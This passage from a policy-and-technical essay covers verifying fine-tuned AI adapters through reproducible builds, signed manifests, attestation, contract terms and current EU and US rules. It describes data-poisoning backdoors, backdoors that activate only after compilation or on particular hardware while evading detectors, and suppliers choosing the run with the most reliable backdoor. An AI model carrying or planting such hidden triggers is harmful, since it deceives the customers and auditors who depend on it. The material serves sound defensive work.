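The standard remedy is to use a second, unrelated compiler. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops this into a full method. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the result should match it bit for bit. A change can escape this check only if the second compiler contains a matching one or if the change is visible in the source code.

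This could confirm that open-source compilers used to build the container match their source, but it can't cover NVIDIA's closed libraries, the GPU driver or the chip. The insurer also can't test the training itself by switching to another vendor's arithmetic library, because two untampered libraries usually round differently and produce different adapters.

Methods that give the same bits on different chips avoid that problem. CertiSum produced identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, which makes it much less likely that either chip altered them. But both runs used CertiSum's own code. Retraining with different software requires fewer resources but, as with RepOps, would reliably expose only large alterations.

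Attacking one insurer through a GPU library would take enormous effort, and any of the library's other users might discover it. Poisoning the training data might take a few dozen letters, so the insurer should check the letters first.

### The same weights can behave differently

Testing the verified adapter on one machine doesn't show how it behaves on another. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied compilers that rearrange a model's calculations to make it run faster. In their initial tests, compiling changed a model's outputs by a millionth or less. They then built models with a backdoor trigger that exploits such differences. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with the models, but after compilation it worked every time. The compilers were official, unmodified versions, so checking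 them for a backdoor would have found nothing.

They also examined 100 popular models that nobody had attacked, and in 31 of them found inputs for which compilation alone changed the prediction. The search looked for inputs where the model's top two answers were nearly tied, which makes this result less alarming.

CertiK, a security company, has shown a similar effect between chips. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), a Qwen model given the greeting "hello Mr Andersen" replied politely on an NVIDIA A100 but made the agent software open the Calculator app on a MacBook. CertiK had trained the model to behave differently depending on whether the hardware rounds subnormal numbers to zero, which the Mac does and the A100 doesn't.

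The insurer should therefore run its acceptance test on the compiled model and on the same type of hardware as the live service.

### A genuine record of a selected run

A build record describes the run that produced the delivered adapter and needn't mention any others, so a dishonest supplier could train several versions and deliver the one with the most reliable backdoor. Lelle's results give some idea of how much runs can differ. Three adapters, each trained with the second trigger and 25 poisoned examples, had backdoors that worked 67%, 82% and 90% of the time. The seed determined the starting weights, the data order and which examples were poisoned, so the results don't show how much difference the starting weights alone would make.

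An honest supplier may also train many versions and deliver the one that scores best. This is good practice, but the winning score overstates how good that version is. Suppose forty adapters each have a 90% chance of writing an acceptable letter, and the supplier tests them all on the same 200 claims. If their mistakes are independent, luck alone will typically raise the best score to about 94%. On new claims, that adapter will again get about 90% right. Real adapters tend to fail on the same difficult claims, so the effect is probably smaller.

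Even if the insurer chooses the seed late, the supplier can try different learning rates or data mixtures beforehand. If it has seen the acceptance test, it can also add training letters that resemble the test claims. It would have to declare those letters, but the rebuild would still match. The insurer therefore needs to test the adapter on claims the supplier has never seen, whether or not the adapter has been rebuilt.

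### What it's worth to know which data to read

Defenders of rebuilds can accept all this and still argue that a match lets the insurer know where to look. Without one, the insurer could read all 16,000 letters and still miss a backdoor from a letter outside the set. Donaghy and colleagues similarly argue that, for Open-1B, exact replay rules out undisclosed data that statistical checks can miss.

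How much this helps depends on whether anyone can read the data. The table gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one of 25 poisoned letters, and how long the sample takes to read at two minutes a letter.

| Letters read | Time | Chance with 16,000 letters | Chance with 1 million letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 hours | 14% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 80% | 2.5% |
| 4,000 | 133 hours | over 99.9% | 10% |

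The number of poisoned examples needed hardly grows with the dataset, so sampling becomes much less useful as the dataset gets larger. Whoever reads the sample also has to recognise a poisoned letter, and one that wrongly accepts a claim may look normal until somebody compares it with the claim file.

Software can search the whole set for an unusual phrase that keeps appearing with the same decision, but this won't find a trigger like AISLE's, which is a situation rather than a phrase. The insurer could also have a language model read every letter alongside its claim file. If that model were the size of the insurer's own base model, reading the letters without the claim files would take about half as much computation as training the adapter. The defenders' argument is therefore strong for the insurer, because the letters are its own and it can check them all.

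If the training data is secret, the argument is much weaker. An auditor or protected hardware can confirm the match, but the customer still can't inspect the examples. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose commitments that let a supplier prove that a particular item is absent from the training data without revealing the rest. A customer could use this to check for a collection already known to be poisoned, but not for poisoned examples that nobody has identified.

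The commitment can still help later. If the adapter starts accepting strange claims two years from now, a court could order the supplier to produce the data behind the published root, and the supplier couldn't substitute a cleaner set. That should deter a supplier that expects to stay in business, but it would do less to deter a contractor who slips 25 examples into the supplier's data and then moves on.

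## What customers and regulators can require

A contract term is more useful if it specifies a test with a clear pass or fail, such as "The auditor repeats all 1,000 steps on one H100, and the resulting weights file has the SHA-256 hash in the signed manifest." "The supplier will make its training reproducible as far as possible" is a poor term because no test result could breach it.

### Six requirements

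The table lists six things a customer can demand, roughly in order of difficulty. All of them depend on the signed file in the first row. The costs are rough estimates for the example adapter.

| Requirement | What the supplier hands over | The adapter passes if | Likely cost | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed file | Model profile, detached signature, signer's identity | The signature verifies for exactly that identity, with no unsigned files | Minutes, once set up | Everyone |
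| Signed file with build record | The full list of inputs and settings | Every field is complete, and every hash fits a file that somebody still holds | A day or two of an engineer's time at first | Anyone who may want a rebuild later |
| Attested build | A hardware-signed report linking code, inputs and adapter | The report is genuine, and its hashes match the approved code and the adapter | A GPU with a protected mode, and several days of set-up | Customers who can't see the data or base model |
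| Rebuild on the same hardware | Code, container, data, step hashes | The rebuilt files have the signed hashes | $2 or $3 of GPU time, and a few days' work the first time | Customers who own the data |
| Rebuild on different hardware | The same, plus the special arithmetic library | The hashes also match on a second, named type of GPU | About $54 for two nine-hour runs, plus any licence fee | Several parties with different machines, or very long-lived adapters |
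| Continuing proof of what is served | Attestation reports, or batch sizes and activation hashes for every answer | Each report contains the approved adapter's hash, or a random sample of answers can be reproduced exactly | A few GPU hours per sample | Customers whose supplier runs the service |

The signature should cover the whole model profile, not just the weights, but publishers on open model sites rarely sign everything, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026).

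The test for a build record confirms only that the record is complete, not that the supplier followed it.

A customer needn't adopt these requirements in order. The insurer owns the letters and the supplier runs the service, so the insurer should ask for a build record, a rebuild on the same hardware and continuing proof. It can skip the attested build. A charity that downloads a public adapter to sort its post could reasonably require only the signature.

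### Terms for the insurer's contract

A lawyer would have to adapt the wording, but the substance could be as follows:

1. Before training, the supplier sends the insurer the complete build record except for the seed. The insurer then chooses the seed, and neither side changes the record afterwards.
2. The supplier keeps the base model, tokenizer, code, container, step hashes and checkpoints for ten years after delivery, or for two years after the insurer stops using the adapter, whichever is later. The insurer keeps the letters, their order and the finished tokens. The supplier deletes its copies of these once the adapter has passed.
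3. Within 30 days of delivery, a named auditor repeats the training on one H100 80 GB with the recorded driver and container. The auditor works on the insurer's machine, may read the supplier's code but not keep it, and reports only the result, the first step that differs and the likely cause.
4. The adapter passes if the rebuilt weights and configuration files have the hashes in the signed manifest. Logs, README files and signatures may differ. The weights may not differ at all.
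5. The supplier gives ten working days' notice before changing the adapter, base model, chat template, number format, serving software or GPU model. For an urgent security fix, it gives notice within 24 hours. Every new adapter needs its own build record and rebuild.
6. The supplier saves the adapter's hash, the batch sizes and an activation hash for every letter. Each quarter, the insurer picks 300 letters at random and has the auditor reproduce them.
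7. If a rebuild fails, the insurer goes on using the last adapter that passed, if there is one. Both sides repeat the run within five working days and look for the first step that differs.

The consequences should depend on the cause:

| Cause of the mismatch | What follows |
|---|---|
| The auditor's set-up | The auditor repeats the test, and the insurer pays |
| A mistake in the build record, or a faulty GPU at the supplier | The supplier retrains at its own cost, with a corrected record and a new seed |
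| Undeclared data, or a change after training | The insurer may end the contract and recover its fee |
| None found within 30 days | The insurer may reject the adapter |

The second row requires retraining because locking the record before training would achieve nothing if the supplier could later correct it to fit the delivered adapter. The insurer could also hold back a fifth of the fee until the rebuild matches, which would encourage the supplier to try a rebuild itself first.

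At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the inputs for ten years costs about $100. They come to perhaps 40 GB, most of it the base model and the container.

The auditor needs some independence from both companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets audit rules for developers of the largest models, and the two companies could adopt several of them. The auditor and the audited company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. In return, the audited company may insist on confidentiality, review on its own premises, and limits on copying and note-taking.

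### What current rules require

None of the main rules and guidance on AI documentation or security requires anyone to repeat a training run, although Illinois does require an outside audit.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks for | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Technical documentation, operating logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
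| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | Protection against tampering, a list of software components | 11 December 2027 (incident and vulnerability reporting since September 2026) |
| Illinois act | Mainly large developers of frontier models | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |
| G7 guidance | Anyone, voluntarily | A bill of materials with hashes and model lineage | Published in May 2026 |

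*Annex IV* of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to include the steps of development, any pre-trained models and how the provider modified them, the computing resources used, the origin of the training data, and signed and dated test reports. A supplier could describe the example as "LoRA fine-tuning of an open 8-billion-parameter model on 16,000 claims letters, using one H100 for 45 minutes". That description, with a fuller account of the data, might satisfy the relevant entries, but nobody could rebuild the adapter from it without the seed, the data order and the software versions.

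The provider must write this documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11* allows smaller companies to use a simplified form, which may be even less useful to a rebuilder. The record-keeping duty in the European Commission's *Article 12* covers events while the system operates, not its training.

Providers must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, and the draft terms above adopt this period. The definition of a provider quoted there also includes a company that has an AI system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. The insurer could therefore be the provider, and it would need the supplier's records to write its own documentation. The Act's high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment for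 life and health insurance, so a system that only drafts claims letters probably falls outside it. The insurer would need a lawyer's opinion on whether the list covers a system that also decides claims.

The EU's July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, come closest to making a rebuild possible. They let the Commission's AI Office demand access to a system, order a company to retain data and documents, and appoint outside auditors. In principle, the AI Office could use these powers to preserve the inputs to a training run. But the powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the insurer's supplier uses a model that someone else developed.

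The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to protect programs, data and configuration against unauthorised changes, and to draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the product's direct dependencies. Checking signatures whenever a server loads an adapter would help with the first duty. Neither duty requires the manufacturer to show how it trained a model. Most of the Act will apply to a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. It is unclear whether an adapter sold on its own counts as a product.

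**State laws.** The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and later fine-tuning. Training the example adapter takes about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of that threshold. Even training its base model on 15 trillion tokens would take less than 1% of the threshold.

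Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, reads the act as requiring safeguards against model weights being stolen or tampered with from January 2027. The official text is narrower. From 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures *unreleased* weights. A yearly audit checks whether the developer has complied with these rules. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the act doesn't require the auditor to reproduce any weights. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

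DLA Piper (2026) describes the California and New York laws as very similar to Illinois's in scope and substance, except for Illinois's audit. The California and New York laws are therefore unlikely to help a customer who wants a rebuild.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends that an AI bill of materials list a model's hash, its author's digital signature, and the model it was fine-tuned from. These fields would be useful in a build record. However, the hash may cover the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", so two suppliers could hash different things. A customer should specify which files the hash must cover.

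The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. In July, CISA published separate guidance on software in general, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which also applies to AI software and online services. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises organisations that buy software to request SBOMs. Suppliers could use the CycloneDX file format, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes is now the international standard ECMA-424.

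### Reproducibility as the new copyleft

Hatta wants the rules to go further and proposes reproducible builds as the replacement for copyleft. Copyleft licences such as the GPL allow anyone to copy and change a program as long as they pass on the source code under the same terms. In Hatta's view, this protected users only because people could turn the source code into the program by a known procedure. AI models lack that connection between source and result. Even the most complete class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which calls for all 17 components of a model's development, doesn't guarantee that a rebuild gives the same weights.

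AI is also making copyleft easier to avoid. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days and released it under a licence without copyleft terms. One analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well for the rewrite to be independent, and the legal question remains open. If rewriting takes this little work, a licence on source code protects much less than it used to, so Hatta would instead regulate the procedure that produces a system.

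Hatta's requirements include a complete list of inputs, deterministic training, declared hardware and independent checks. He would impose these four on advanced systems used in government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine, starting with small, specialised models because they are cheap to retrain.

The argument is strongest for public adapters trained on public data, where anyone can do the check. It is harder to apply to the insurer's adapter, which an auditor can reproduce exactly but the public can't, because the letters are private. A rule that made public reproducibility a condition of sale would ban such adapters even if the supplier were honest. Copyleft is also enforceable under copyright law, whereas reproducibility has legal force only if a contract, a licence or a purchasing rule requires it.

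### A published hash for every deployed version

Regulators could set a narrower rule for models that customers reach only over the internet, requiring operators to include a hash in the name of every version they deploy. The operator of such a model can change the weights without changing the name, so a safety report on "version 4.5" may describe a different model from the one customers use a month later.

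The operator could also run its safety tests inside protected hardware, which would tie the complete transcripts to the same hash. It could then leave an encrypted copy of the weights with a third party, to be opened on an agreed date or once public models are as capable. After that, outsiders could hash the copy and repeat the tests.

Publishing hashes would cost very little, and it would stop an operator from producing a different model after an accident and passing it off as the one involved. But a published hash alone doesn't show which model the server is using, so customers would still need attestation or exact replay of answers. The hash should also cover the adapter, chat template, number format and any hidden instructions.

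### Signing without rebuilding

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue, more modestly, that publishers should sign their models and prove certain properties of their training data. They also argue that attackers have already exploited some of the weaknesses in how people share open models. Signatures work for existing models, don't slow training and reveal no secrets. Only a small fraction of public models are signed, so signing all of them would be a large improvement.

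But it wouldn't show whether suppliers had described their training honestly. A sensible general rule might therefore require signatures from everyone and a build record from anyone who sells fine-tuning. It could leave customers to demand a rebuild in their contracts.

### Objections

Rebuilding the example adapter costs a few dollars in GPU time, but applying a rule written for adapters to large models could be prohibitively expensive. At the fivefold slowdown measured for Open-1B, making a $100 million training run reproducible across hardware would add about $400 million, not counting the cost of any rebuild. Hatta accepts that requiring full reproducibility is unrealistic for the largest models, and would let outsiders check samples of the training instead.

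Hatta also answers the objection that such rules favour big companies, arguing that the rules should scale with model size. This only partly solves the problem for adapters because, although the GPU time is trivial, a supplier with three customers needs nearly as many days to set up its recording and signing as one with three hundred. Shared open-source tools would probably help small suppliers more than exemptions would.

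Deterministic settings can make a training run take up to 30% longer. Only the run that produces the delivered adapter has to be deterministic, so the overall slowdown is much smaller if the supplier does dozens of trial runs first to find good hyperparameters.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection. With the letters, the code, the container and every setting, the insurer could train next year's adapter without the supplier, so a supplier may refuse to hand these over or may charge more. Under the draft terms, the code therefore goes to an auditor, who reports only the result. If the supplier won't accept that either, it can offer an attested build.

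A rebuild needs the original letters, so it gives companies a reason to keep personal data longer and copy it more often. Under the draft terms, only the insurer keeps the letters, which it already had. Once the rebuild has matched the signed adapter, the insurer can delete letters as its ordinary rules require. It can then no longer do a complete rebuild, but that seems better than storing policyholders' details for ten years only to satisfy an auditor.

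A company can publish a hash, sign it and file it without anyone comparing it with the model in use. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that this is already a problem with signatures such as NVIDIA's, because checking them when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. The paper describes a Sigstore tool that adds the check automatically in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services across many machines. The tool covers only services that the operator has labelled, so if the operator forgets to label a service, its model isn't checked.

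The insurer can guard against this by extending its one-byte test to the service. Once a year, the supplier would show that a test copy of the service will not start when given an altered adapter.
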